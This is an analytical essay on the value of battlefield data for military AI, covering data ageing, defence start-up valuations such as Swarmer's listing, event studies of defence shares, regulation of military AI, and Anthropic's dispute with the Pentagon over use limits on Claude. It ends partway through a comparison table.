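A model loses accuracy when conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem engineers call domain shift. A model trained to recognize tanks in summer footage may miss one covered in snow. In a war, the enemy causes much of the shift on purpose. Russian crews weld metal sheds over their tanks until they look like barns, so a model trained only on bare tanks has to be retrained.

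The recordings become outdated at different rates. The shape of a howitzer and the heat of a running engine change slowly. Disguises change over months. Drone designs at the front change about every six weeks, according to CUAS Hub, and Russian forces may need only days to adapt to a new device. Records of jamming probably become outdated fastest, and neither the Dataroom nor Avengers Labs lists them among its contents. Companies that want them may have to fly their own drones at the front.

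Suppose combat frames lose half their training value every six months, or about 11 percent each month. A company that starts with five million fresh frames and adds none would have the equivalent of 2.5 million after six months and 1.25 million after a year.

Suppose a rival starts with nothing and adds 500,000 new frames at the end of each month. After a year its oldest frames have lost most of their value, but the twelve batches together are worth 500,000 × (1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + … + 0.891¹¹), or about 3.4 million new frames. The rival overtakes the older archive in the seventh month.

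| Months elapsed | Five million frames, no additions | Rival adding 500,000 a month | Rival adding 200,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 million | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.54 million | 1.34 million | 0.54 million |
| 6 | 2.50 million | 2.29 million | 0.92 million |
| 9 | 1.77 million | 2.96 million | 1.19 million |
| 12 | 1.25 million | 3.44 million | 1.37 million |

Ageing explains only part of how quickly a rival catches up. A rival adding 500,000 frames a month would reach five million in ten months even if frames never lost value. The effect of ageing is clearer with the slower rival, which would need more than two years to catch up without ageing but does so within twelve months if frames have a six-month half-life. With that half-life, the holder of the archive would have to add about 545,000 frames a month to keep its value from falling.

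The half-life is invented, and nobody seems to have published a measured one. Armies could measure it fairly easily by training a model on frames up to a given date and testing it on footage from each later month. The calculation also overstates the value of extra frames, because each additional million usually improves a model less than the million before. The rival's lead of 3.4 million to 1.25 million might therefore mean only a few points of accuracy. Old frames also have a use that the calculation leaves out, because engineers can train a model on the whole archive and then adjust it with a much smaller set of recent pictures.

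Still, the example suggests that lasting permission to use the data is better for a company than a one-off purchase. Fairlamb thinks Ukraine's advantage is that it constantly updates its data. The Avengers frames are most useful while Delta keeps adding to them, so companies that have already trained a model will need to come back next year, which gives Ukraine some power over them.

If the fighting stopped, Ukraine would be in the position of the company in the example that holds five million frames and adds none. But Russia would no longer see which disguises fail each day, so its equipment would probably change more slowly, and the archive might stay useful longer. The archive couldn't show what Russian engineers did after the fighting stopped, out of sight of Ukrainian drones.

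### Whether it works in another war

How well a model transfers to another war depends on how closely that war resembles the footage it was trained on. Interceptors are the easiest case. Russia fires versions of Iran's Shahed drone at Ukraine, and Gulf countries face the Shahed too. A model trained to spot Shaheds over Ukraine should need only modest changes for the Gulf, mostly for heat and haze. Models trained in Ukraine would probably also work well for NATO armies on Russia's border, which expect to face the same enemy on similar terrain.

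A war over Taiwan would differ much more from the training data collected in Ukraine. Ships would matter more than trenches, the background in images would be water, and Chinese equipment looks different from Russian. Software for flying without satellite signals might carry over better than software for recognizing targets, but it needs landmarks to follow, and the open sea has none. Engineers would know from Ukraine to prepare for jamming, but Chinese jammers could use other frequencies and methods.

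Macaulay describes the Ukrainian platform as a way to close the gap between clean computer simulations and a messy battlefield. It closes that gap for only one battlefield, so a high score on Ukrainian footage doesn't reliably predict performance on an Asian buyer's coast.

### What Chinese police data did for AI companies

The best evidence that government data can make a company more productive comes from Chinese facial-recognition companies. Many of them won contracts from local police and other public-security agencies, and some of those contracts gave them a great deal of surveillance video. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) examines whether the companies then produced more software for commercial customers.

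Any government contract brings money and prestige as well as data, so the study separated data-rich contracts from data-scarce ones, based on each agency's capacity to collect surveillance video. It then compared how much new software companies developed before and after winning each kind. To use invented numbers, if companies with data-scarce contracts went from four commercial products to seven, and companies with data-rich contracts went from four to ten, the three extra products would be the estimated effect of the data, because both groups got a contract. The actual method, called triple differences, adds a further comparison to remove other differences between the groups.

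In one study, companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with data-scarce ones. The study's explanation is that companies can reuse both the data and the algorithms trained on it. The study counts software products, so it doesn't establish that the extra programs were good or sold well.

Part of this explanation applies to Ukraine. British companies can't take frames home from Avengers Labs, but they can reuse the models they train and what their engineers learn by training them. Sintela's cable sensor, which started at a defence site and may move on to airports and railways, would be an example of this.

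Police video is easier to reuse commercially than combat data, though, because finding a face in it is almost the same task as finding one at an office door. The Chinese companies could sell nearly the same product to police and businesses. Few businesses need to detect artillery, so the gains from combat data are more likely to reach civilian products through navigation, thermal imaging or the detection of small drones near airports. Police video also stays useful for much longer than footage of the front, where targets change every few weeks to avoid detection. A company might therefore gain a great deal from the war while it has access, but keep much less of that gain than the Chinese companies did.

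Britain could test this with its own scheme. If it accepts some applicants and turns down others of similar quality, it could compare what the two groups produce over the next few years. With at most twelve companies in the scheme, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

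## Whether combat use raises what a firm is worth

A company may have access to combat data for only a year or two, but it can go on telling investors about the war for much longer. Investors now pay far more for defence start-ups than they did in 2022. Anduril was valued at $8.5 billion in December 2022, and *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives a figure of $61 billion by July 2026. Ukraine was using Anduril's drones for part of that time, which may have contributed to the rise. But military budgets and enthusiasm for AI also grew, and either could have raised the price of a company whose products had never been used in combat.

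### Three causes of a higher price

Suppose a start-up has a 10 percent chance of winning an order worth $500 million a year, and investors pay four dollars for each dollar of annual sales they expect. They would value the company at 0.10 × $500 million × 4, or $200 million. A good combat record might double its chance of winning the order. Larger military budgets might raise the order to $750 million a year, and enthusiasm for AI might persuade investors to pay eight dollars instead of four. With all three changes, the company would be worth 0.20 × $750 million × 8, or $1.2 billion. An outsider would see only the sixfold rise, although the combat record by itself would have doubled the company's value.

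Each cause should affect a different set of companies. Larger budgets help makers of tanks and frigates as well as drones. Enthusiasm for AI helps software companies that have never sold to an army, but does little for jammer makers. A combat record should raise a company's price above those of rivals that sell similar products to the same customers. Such rivals are hard to find, because start-ups usually differ in much more than their combat records.

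### Swarmer's share sale

When Swarmer joined the Nasdaq exchange in March 2026, it had unusually little to offer investors besides its combat record. Its software lets one operator direct many cheap drones. The company is based in Austin, Texas, has teams in Ukraine, Poland and Estonia, and had 62 employees when it listed. It sold three million shares at $5 each, raising $15 million, according to *Swarmer*, a profile by Renaissance Capital, which analyses new listings. Its 2025 revenue was $309,920, slightly less than in 2024, and came from one former customer.

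Swarmer's shares closed at $31 on 17 March, their first day of trading. Stock Analysis' *Swarmer, Inc (SWMR)* lists 12.35 million shares. At $5 a share, the company was worth about $62 million, or 199 times its 2025 revenue, and at $31 it was worth about $383 million, or more than 1,200 times. Garfinkle reports that early-stage defence start-ups tend to be valued at 17 to 50 times revenue, though some go higher.

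The $383 million figure is rather artificial. The three million shares on sale were worth $93 million at the closing price, and the calculation applies that price to nine million others outside the sale. When many buyers compete for a small number of shares, a fairly small amount of money can multiply the value of the whole company.

Swarmer (2026) made the war the main selling point of its prospectus for investors. Erik Prince, the company's chairman and the founder of the private military company Blackwater, wrote in an opening letter that investors were "rightly skeptical of unproven claims". He cited more than 100,000 missions in Ukraine since April 2024 and argued that the data from them gave Swarmer an advantage that "cannot be replicated in laboratories or simulations".

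The mission count doesn't show how much the software did. In a company description on Renaissance Capital's page, Swarmer says that the drones operated "at varying degrees of autonomy", so a mission may count even if a pilot did most of the flying. The description also dates the first combat use to 2023, earlier than Prince's letter does. Neither passage gives the number of hits or lost drones. Swarmer's combined revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes to about $6 per mission. Either it was charging almost nothing for the software, or its users were unwilling to pay much.

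Investors could have known all this before they bought. Swarmer filed for its listing on 2 February and expected a price of $4 to $6. Its combat record helps explain why anyone would pay $5 a share for a company with so little revenue, but it can't explain the jump to $31, because the record did not change between Monday's pricing and Tuesday's close. Underwriters, the banks that run such sales, often price small listings too low, but seldom by a factor of six.

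News from Iran explains the rally in Swarmer's shares better than the company's combat record does. Market watchers told Bloomberg Law that the rally reflected the Iran war's effect on the outlook for the defence industry. Barchart's *Swarmer stock keeps surging higher after drone company debut* (2026) reports that the shares rose another 42 percent on 2 April as President Trump threatened to hit Iran "extremely hard". That threat did not change Swarmer's combat record, which was in Ukraine.

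| Date in 2026 | Share price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March, offer | $5 | Renaissance Capital |
| 17 March, first close | $31 | DroneXL |
| 18 March, high during the day | $65.04 | DroneXL |
| 20 March, close | $36.71 | Bloomberg Law |
| 21 August, close | $42.49 | Equibles |
| Mid-October, close | $9.85 | Stock Analysis |

The March 20 closing price comes from Bloomberg Law's *Drone Tech Maker's 1,000% Surge Shows Latest Wall Street Fad* (2026), and the August price from Equibles' *SWMR · Swarmer, Inc*, a page of share data. At some point the shares peaked at $83.30. Stock Analysis reports that by mid-October they had fallen 88 percent from that peak but were still worth nearly twice the offer price, and that the company was worth about $157 million. That was still more than 500 times its revenue.

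Swarmer's shares fell from $42 to under $10 in less than two months. Insiders usually agree not to sell for about 180 days after a listing. If Swarmer's insiders did so, they became free to sell in mid-September. The company had also issued millions of new shares. Both would have pushed the price down by ending the scarcity that had helped to raise it.

Swarmer gained a good deal while its share price was high. The company had an equity line, an arrangement in which an investor buys new shares whenever the company chooses to sell them. It had raised $26.8 million this way by 10 August, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That is more than it raised in the listing, and enough to cover almost four quarters of losses at the second-quarter level of $7.3 million.

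Sales are a better test of what the combat record was worth to buyers. Swarmer's prospectus listed $16.3 million of firm commitments for the next 12 to 24 months, but DroneXL pointed out that it did not specify whether these were signed contracts. The company's revenue was $297,748 in the twelve months to June 2026, slightly lower than a year earlier. Swarmer says accounting rules limited how much revenue it could recognise from its major deals.

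Swarmer's public mission count has also stalled. The company claimed 82,000 missions in October 2025 and more than 100,000 in its prospectus, an increase of about 4,500 a month. At that pace the total would have passed 140,000 by November 2026, but Swarmer (2026) still reported "more than 100,000" in its third-quarter results. Swarmer may have reused an old phrase, but companies usually update a figure they advertise when it grows.

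### Prices of firms with good and poor records

Shield AI, which makes the V-BAT, is a much larger business than Swarmer. In March 2026 it raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion, up from $5.6 billion (Mathews, 2026, *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*). The new valuation is about 23 times the year's forecast revenue. The V-BAT's success after Shield AI made it resistant to jamming may well have helped raise the valuation, but the company flew few missions in Ukraine compared with local makers.

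Those local makers are much cheaper to buy. Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer of ground robots, agreed in September to sell itself to Swarmer. secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Swarmer's filing, reports that Ratel has more than 300 employees, $86 million of contracts for 2026 and about 37 percent of the Ukrainian defence ministry's spending on ground robots. The maximum price of $224 million was only 2.6 times the value of those contracts.

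Most of the payment is in Swarmer's shares, and the maximum price depends on Ratel meeting targets through 2028. That maximum is $14.4 million in cash and about 5.5 million shares, so the $224 million headline price is based on a share price of about $38. If the number of shares is fixed, the whole package was worth about $68 million at October's price of $9.85. Ratel, with $86 million of orders from an army at war, would then cost less than half as much as Swarmer, which had less than $300,000 of revenue.

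Some Ukrainian companies have no outside valuation. Kvertus reportedly makes 5,000 jammers and other electronic-warfare units a month, but neither it nor Infozahyst, another established supplier, has raised much disclosed venture funding, if any, according to Smith (2026) in *Ukraine 2025 defence tech investment topped $57.2M*.

| Company | Record in Ukraine | What investors or buyers paid | Reported by |
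|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Ukraine's security service dropped its Altius; the Ghost needed a redesign | $61 billion valuation, July 2026 | Garfinkle |
| Shield AI | V-BAT failed under jamming at first; over 35 missions in 2025 | $12.7 billion valuation, March 2026 | Mathews |
| UFORCE | More than 300,000 combat flights by one drone type | $6 billion valuation, November 2026 | Fox and Lion |
| Ratel | About 37 percent of state spending on ground robots | Up to $224 million, September 2026 | secwatch.observer |
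| Swarmer | More than 100,000 missions with its software | $157 million market value, October 2026 | Stock Analysis |
| Kvertus | Reported output of 5,000 units a month | Little or no disclosed venture funding | Smith |

Investors don't pay mainly for combat use, or Anduril would not be at the top and Kvertus at the bottom. Customers matter more. Anduril and Shield AI sell to the Pentagon, which has the world's largest military budget, while Ratel sells mostly to a ministry that is short of money. Investors in Ukraine also have to worry about missiles hitting the factory. Taras Semenuk, whose company HULESS raised about $500,000, told UNITED24 Media's *Why Global Investors Are Pouring Millions Into Ukraine's Combat-Tested Defense Tech* that he had to use a British company because foreign investors don't understand Ukrainian law. In the same article, Artem Moroz, head of investments at Brave1,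 estimates that a Ukrainian company would cost at least ten times as much if it were American, and at least three times as much if it were elsewhere in Europe. Moroz has a reason to call Ukrainian firms underpriced, because he is trying to attract buyers, but the gap between Ratel's price and Shield AI's is close to his American estimate.

A combat record may still be worth something. Anduril sells many products besides the drones that struggled in Ukraine, and its investors may have decided that engineers who fix their failures are worth backing. A combat record may also help a company once it has access to rich customers. UFORCE, which began in Ukraine but is based in London, has both. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2026 and at $6 billion eight months later. Flying 300,000 missions probably takes years, so most of the record must already have existed in March. The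 higher valuation must have had another cause, perhaps the Iran war or the prospect of British public money.

Skydio's early drones did poorly at the front, yet Axon invested $1.2 billion in the company in November 2026, Resilience Media reported. Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police, so it presumably cares more about how the drones perform over American cities than in combat.

The three German strike-drone and reconnaissance companies are harder to compare, because their widely reported valuations date from 2025 and later rounds may have changed them. Investors valued Helsing at €12 billion in June 2025, two months after Ukrainian soldiers' complaints about its software became public. Stark reached about $500 million that August, when it was about a year old, and its drones missed all four targets in trials two months later. Quantum Systems, whose reconnaissance drones Ukrainian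 units had flown since 2022, passed €3 billion in November. Quantum had far more experience in the war than Stark, which fits the idea that combat experience raises a firm's value, but it was also older and had many more sales. Helsing's higher valuation fits that idea less well.

### The money that has not reached Ukraine

PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, counted $57.2 million of disclosed venture investment in Ukrainian defence technology across 28 deals in 2025, up from $37.9 million in 2024 and $0.2 million in 2023. Ukraine's purchases from the sector came to about $6.8 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion for drones, $250 million for ground robots and $220 million for electronic warfare. Disclosed venture investment that year was therefore less than 1% of purchases.

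Comparing the two numbers can mislead, because investment is money for growth and purchases are sales. A manufacturer with steady orders may not want a venture fund as a shareholder. PitchBook's count leaves out undisclosed deals. Brave1's total for the year is roughly double, partly because its estimates include grants, according to Smith. Even Brave1's total is tiny compared with the $19.8 billion that venture funds put into defence technology worldwide in the first three months of 2026.

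Ukrainian manufacturers could have produced about $35 billion of equipment in 2025, five times what the country could pay for. More combat experience won't help a company much if its only customer has run out of money, which is why exports matter so much to investors. PitchBook thinks drone airframes are too easy to copy and prefers companies that make jamming-resistant navigation, secure communications and autonomy software. This preference makes commercial sense, since a rival can take apart a captured or purchased drone more easily than it can reproduce years of software development.

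According to Smith, PitchBook was still waiting in July 2026 for a financing round of more than $50 million, a disclosed exit after Swarmer's, export contracts that led to accepted deliveries, and Ukrainian companies that kept their intellectual property and revenue. An exit is a sale or listing that lets early investors take their money out.

UFORCE's $700 million round in November 2026 was fourteen times the financing mark. Its $6 billion valuation also exceeded an earlier estimate for the entire sector. Roman Sulzhyk, founder of the investment fund Resist.ua, had told UNITED24 Media that Ukrainian defence technology was worth about $1–2 billion in total, and might reach $5–10 billion if the country exported on a large scale after the war. But UFORCE is a London company, and PitchBook had asked for Ukrainian companies that don't lose their technology and revenue to a foreign owner. Swarmer,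 the sector's best-known listing, is a Texas company. Ukraine's largest successes with investors so far have involved moving the parent company abroad.

Ratel's sale to Swarmer would be the next exit, but it had not closed by 10 November, when Swarmer (2026) published more details. When the companies announced the deal, it still needed Ukrainian antitrust approval and a vote by Swarmer's shareholders. Ratel's owners would mostly receive shares in Swarmer, the previous exit, which is a weaker sign of demand than a cash purchase by an established arms maker. If the deal closes, Ratel too will have an American parent.

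Export deliveries are the least settled of the four. On 1 July 2026 Ukraine approved a procedure for transferring weapons and technology to partner countries and promised export permits within 30 days of an application. By 7 July it had signed nine drone agreements with other governments. Those agreements make deliveries possible, but PitchBook asked for equipment that a foreign buyer has received and accepted.

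### How an event study works

Investors can revalue a listed company within minutes of news from a war, so economists use share prices to estimate how much the news was worth. They can't simply look at whether a share rose that day, because the whole market may have risen or fallen too. An event study estimates what the share would have done without the news and subtracts it:

abnormal return = the share's actual return − (α + β × the market's return)

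The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier, quiet period. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. Suppose a defence company has an α of zero and a β of 0.8, the market falls 4 percent on the day of an invasion, and the company's share rises 6 percent. The researcher would have expected a fall of 3.2 percent, so the abnormal return is 9.2 percent.

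Investors may need several days to work out what an event means, and news sometimes leaks beforehand, so researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over a period around the event to get a cumulative abnormal return. *The gruesome murder of Jamal Khashoggi* (2018), an event study of Saudi shares after the journalist's killing, uses three periods, which start two, five and ten trading days before the event and end the same number of days after it.

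Researchers judge whether a result could be chance by comparing it with the share's normal fluctuations. If the share's abnormal return usually varies by about 2 percentage points a day, the total over three days should vary by about 2 × √3, or 3.5 points. A cumulative abnormal return of 10 points over three days would then be hard to dismiss as chance. But defence shares tend to move together, so a hundred companies rising on the same day provide much less evidence than a hundred separate events.

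### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The largest arms makers gained an average of about 10 percentage points of cumulative abnormal return after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *The market dynamics of military conflict* (2026) in *Defence and Peace Economics*. The SAFE Finance Blog, which appears to describe the same research, reports that European companies accounted for the effect and that their average gain exceeded 20 percent after a month.

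Few of these companies had a new combat record after one month. But on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces, and other European governments soon promised to spend more. The study can't fully separate the effect of the war from that of the budgets, because its one-month period includes both. But the gains were concentrated in Europe, which suggests that investors were mainly expecting orders.

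In *Geopolitical Shocks and Asset Pricing*, Adnan, Khan and colleagues (2025) examined why some of 370 defence and aerospace companies responded more strongly to the invasion than others. Martins (2024) studied the world's 100 largest listed defence companies and found larger abnormal returns for those that earned a larger share of their revenue from defence. Bigger budgets or a general belief that weapons had become more valuable would produce that pattern, even if investors did not know how any particular weapon had performed.

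Studies disagree about how defence shares reacted to the Hamas attack of October 2023. The SAFE Finance Blog reports no statistically significant abnormal returns for the same companies that had gained in 2022, including the American ones. Martins found a positive short-term reaction. A study summarised by the asset manager Mirova found that Israeli defence shares rose, but that the rise did not spread to the rest of the world. The studies use different companies and methods, so one could detect a small jump that faded within days while another missed it. The reaction outside Israel was much weaker than in 2022, even though Israel was using a great deal of new military technology in Gaza. Israel's military spending soared, but most other governments did not increase their budgets because of that war.

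Little research on the 2026 Iran war has been published yet, and most of the evidence comes from market reports like those on Swarmer. They show that investors wanted defence shares when the news was alarming, but a 42 percent rise in one tiny company is too little evidence to judge a whole industry.

Ceasefire news provides a check, because it threatens a company's future orders without changing its past record. Rimmer's *The war's not over* reports that European defence shares fell about 10 percent over a month in late 2025 as an American-backed peace plan for Ukraine took shape. UNN's *Peace talks on Ukraine*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they reached their lowest level in nearly two months on 24 November. These falls are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, so they probably overstate or understate the effect of the talks.

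David Perry, an analyst at JPMorgan, called the selling "unjustified", partly because he thought Ukraine would find the plan unacceptable. Morningstar's *Which European Defense Stocks Are Undervalued?* argues that Europe would still need to rearm after a ceasefire. If so, the value of the large arms makers depends on budgets that could outlast the war. Swarmer is more exposed to a ceasefire. According to Quiver Quantitative, its chairman has warned shareholders that demand in Ukraine may change when the fighting ends.

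Cancelled orders can lower defence share prices without any news from a battlefield. XTB's *European defence stocks in panic* describes how shares in Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Renk fell sharply when Germany cancelled its F126 frigate programme. No country had ever used the F126 in combat, so the fall had nothing to do with a war record. Investors were reconsidering whether governments would buy everything they had promised.

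### What share prices reveal about AI companies

The companies in these studies mostly make aircraft, ammunition, vehicles and ships, so the results are weak evidence about firms whose main product is AI. The method is also hard to apply to firms such as Anduril, Shield AI, Helsing and UFORCE, which are private and have no daily share price. Their valuations change when they raise money, perhaps once a year, and each new valuation reflects everything that has happened since the last one. When Reuters reported Anduril's failures in November 2025, investors' reaction could not be measured from a public share price.

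Swarmer is publicly traded, but it had no trading history before the Iran war from which to estimate its α and β. Palantir has plenty of trading history, but it also sells to businesses and governments far from any front, and its share price moves with opinions about AI in general, so good news from Ukraine would barely affect it.

The AI part of these prices may be inflated. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, said in June 2026 that there was "a bit of a bubble" in defence technology, even though his company benefits from it. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, told Garfinkle that battlefield AI and drones looked especially crowded, though he thought it too early to call the whole sector a bubble. Trae Stephens, an Anduril co-founder who also invests in start-ups, blamed venture funds that have too much money and outbid each other for the same companies. Shield AI still has no programme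 of record, a US military purchase with its own continuing line in the budget, so its $12.7 billion valuation depends partly on orders that the Pentagon has not yet committed to.

Investors react when sales fall short. In November, Red Cat, a listed American drone maker, withdrew its 2026 revenue target of $150–180 million after selling $11.8 million of products in the third quarter, about 70 percent less than analysts expected. Its shares fell about 25 percent before the market opened the next day (Griffith, 2026, *Red Cat Pulls 2026 Revenue Target as Q3 Sales Miss*).

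For private companies, the closest substitute for an event study is to compare the dates of funding talks with the dates of conflicts. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told Mathews that talks over its latest round began in November 2025, before the American raid on Venezuela and the Iran war. Those events can't have started the talks, though they may have raised the final price. A researcher with investors' offers from November and March could estimate how much the two conflicts added. Tseng said investors had become more aware of global instability, and he declined to say whether the company's drones had been used in Iran.

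## How combat use changes a firm's standing with regulators and buyers

Many defence start-ups, like Shield AI, are still waiting for large government orders. Their future depends on their standing with governments, which can improve after their products are used in combat. A government may then exempt a product from rules that apply to civilian AI, make the company a favoured supplier, or give it a say in writing the rules.

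A company may get only some of these gains, and a war can also damage its standing. Palantir became a long-term supplier to the US military, but Anthropic was barred from defence work two months after the military reportedly used its model Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela.

### Rules that military AI escapes

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A system doesn't need to have been used in combat to qualify for this exemption. The European Commission had already left military systems out of its first draft in April 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

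The EU AI Act's military exemption ends when a system is put to a non-military use. Suppose a company sells armies software that recognises vehicles in drone video. If a police force later uses it to follow cars, the Act applies to that use, and the police force must make sure the software complies. If the company markets the software to both armies and police from the start, the company must meet the Act's requirements, although military use of the software remains exempt.

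A combat record doesn't exempt a company from the EU AI Act's requirements. For high-risk uses, which include some police work, the Act requires training data that are relevant to the system's intended purpose and sufficiently representative of it. Combat footage probably wouldn't meet that requirement for software that monitors European streets, so a company moving into civilian markets may have to collect new data.

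Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty falls on states, not companies. Ukraine, Britain and Germany are parties to the treaty. The United States isn't, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method of review, require states to publish the result or give any outside body a right to check it. It is also unclear how far the article covers software that advises people. A system that proposes targets could reasonably count as a means of warfare, but a language model that summarises intercepted messages probably wouldn't, even if an officer chose a target from its summary.

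The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before soldiers receive them, and the military must retest a system after significant changes. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. War can therefore exempt a product from these reviews, but the waiver depends on military need rather than on how well the product has performed.

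### Who checks a commercial model

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the Pentagon checks a commercial language model. The account rests on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. After Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluations before approving it for operational use. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. The Pentagon repeats the process for each new version.

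The Pentagon also checks the supplier. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude was approved for some of the most sensitive unclassified government work in the cloud. These checks mainly cover security, so a company can pass them even if its model often mistakes civilian vehicles for weapons.

Any judgment of Claude's accuracy depends on the Pentagon's own evaluations, whose results are secret. The Pentagon is also the customer, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its independent office for operational testing by about half. Evaluators may also test Claude by itself, while soldiers use it inside Palantir's software, where errors could come from its combination with maps, sensor feeds and other models. The evaluations described in court make Quartz's claim that nobody had rigorously tested generative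 AI for warfare too sweeping, but outsiders cannot tell whether those evaluations resembled combat.

### From emergency purchase to permanent supplier

In an emergency, governments can buy without their usual competitive bidding. American law lets the Pentagon limit competition when delay would seriously harm the government, but such a contract normally can't last more than a year. EU rules also let a government negotiate directly with a defence supplier when a crisis leaves no time for the normal procedure. A company that wins an emergency order still has to secure a long-term contract.

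Few AI products have gained as much standing from combat use as Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested, and Palantir took over much of the work. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried Maven in exercises and then used it to support Ukraine after the 2022 invasion. In February 2024 American forces used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

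Three months later the Army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million over five years. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, shortly after NATO bought a version. In March 2026, during the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a programme of record by the end of September. Congress would still have to fund it each year, but Maven would no longer compete for money as an experiment.

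Combat use may have earned Palantir its status, and the order of events fits that. But Maven had also been through seven years of pilot funding and large exercises before the 2024 contract, and officers who had trained on it wanted to keep it. Other companies' histories suggest that combat use is neither necessary nor sufficient. Germany planned a large order from Stark after Stark's drones had missed every target in trials, and Shield AI has flown in Ukraine since 2024 without getting a programme of record.

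For most of the full-scale war, Ukraine's army bought weapons from Ukrainian companies, but the government effectively stopped the companies from selling abroad. The export procedure that Ukraine approved in July 2026 lets them use their standing with Ukrainian units to win foreign sales, but the government still decides who may export. In 2025 President Zelensky said that the front came first, then the country's stockpiles, then exports. A company whose drones the army wants most could therefore find it hardest to get permission to export them.

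### Claude, the Venezuela raid and the two limits

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* that by February 2026 Claude was the only large language model authorised on the Pentagon's classified networks.

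The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began before the Venezuela raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

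Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Meeting the legal limits on a weapon doesn't ensure that its software works, and Directive 3000.09 does not rule out weapons that strike without a person's approval. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have given Anthropic much less than it wanted.

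The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Officers could reasonably object to needing a company's permission during an attack, although Anthropic's limits were contractual and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

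After US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in a raid on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a Palantir executive how the military had used Claude. Gioino, citing The Hill, wrote that the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and passed it to the Pentagon. Michael later wrote that the exchange raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic said it had not expressed concerns to any partner outside routine technical discussions, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the raid.

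The executive's question may have been about whether Claude could do the job or whether it should, and the evidence doesn't settle which. Michael's own memo described the use as clearly permitted under the existing contract. The public also doesn't know what Claude did in the raid, so it can't judge from this episode how well Claude performed.

### The designations and the strikes on Iran

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

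The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the formal designations under two laws.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the day after the announcements. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US Central Command was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Central Command declined to comment on which systems it used. If the report is right, the military relied on Claude in a war while its leaders were calling the company a danger to national security. They may not have believed the accusation, or they may simply have been unable to remove the software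 so quickly.

Quartz also noted that a targeting error had reportedly killed more than 150 schoolchildren in Iran. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether AI contributed.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had given each court authority over different laws. Later that month, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked Hegseth's order and one of the designations while the case went on. The government then removed its labels and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

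The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to suspend the second designation in April. The war counted against Anthropic. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon secures AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

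| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
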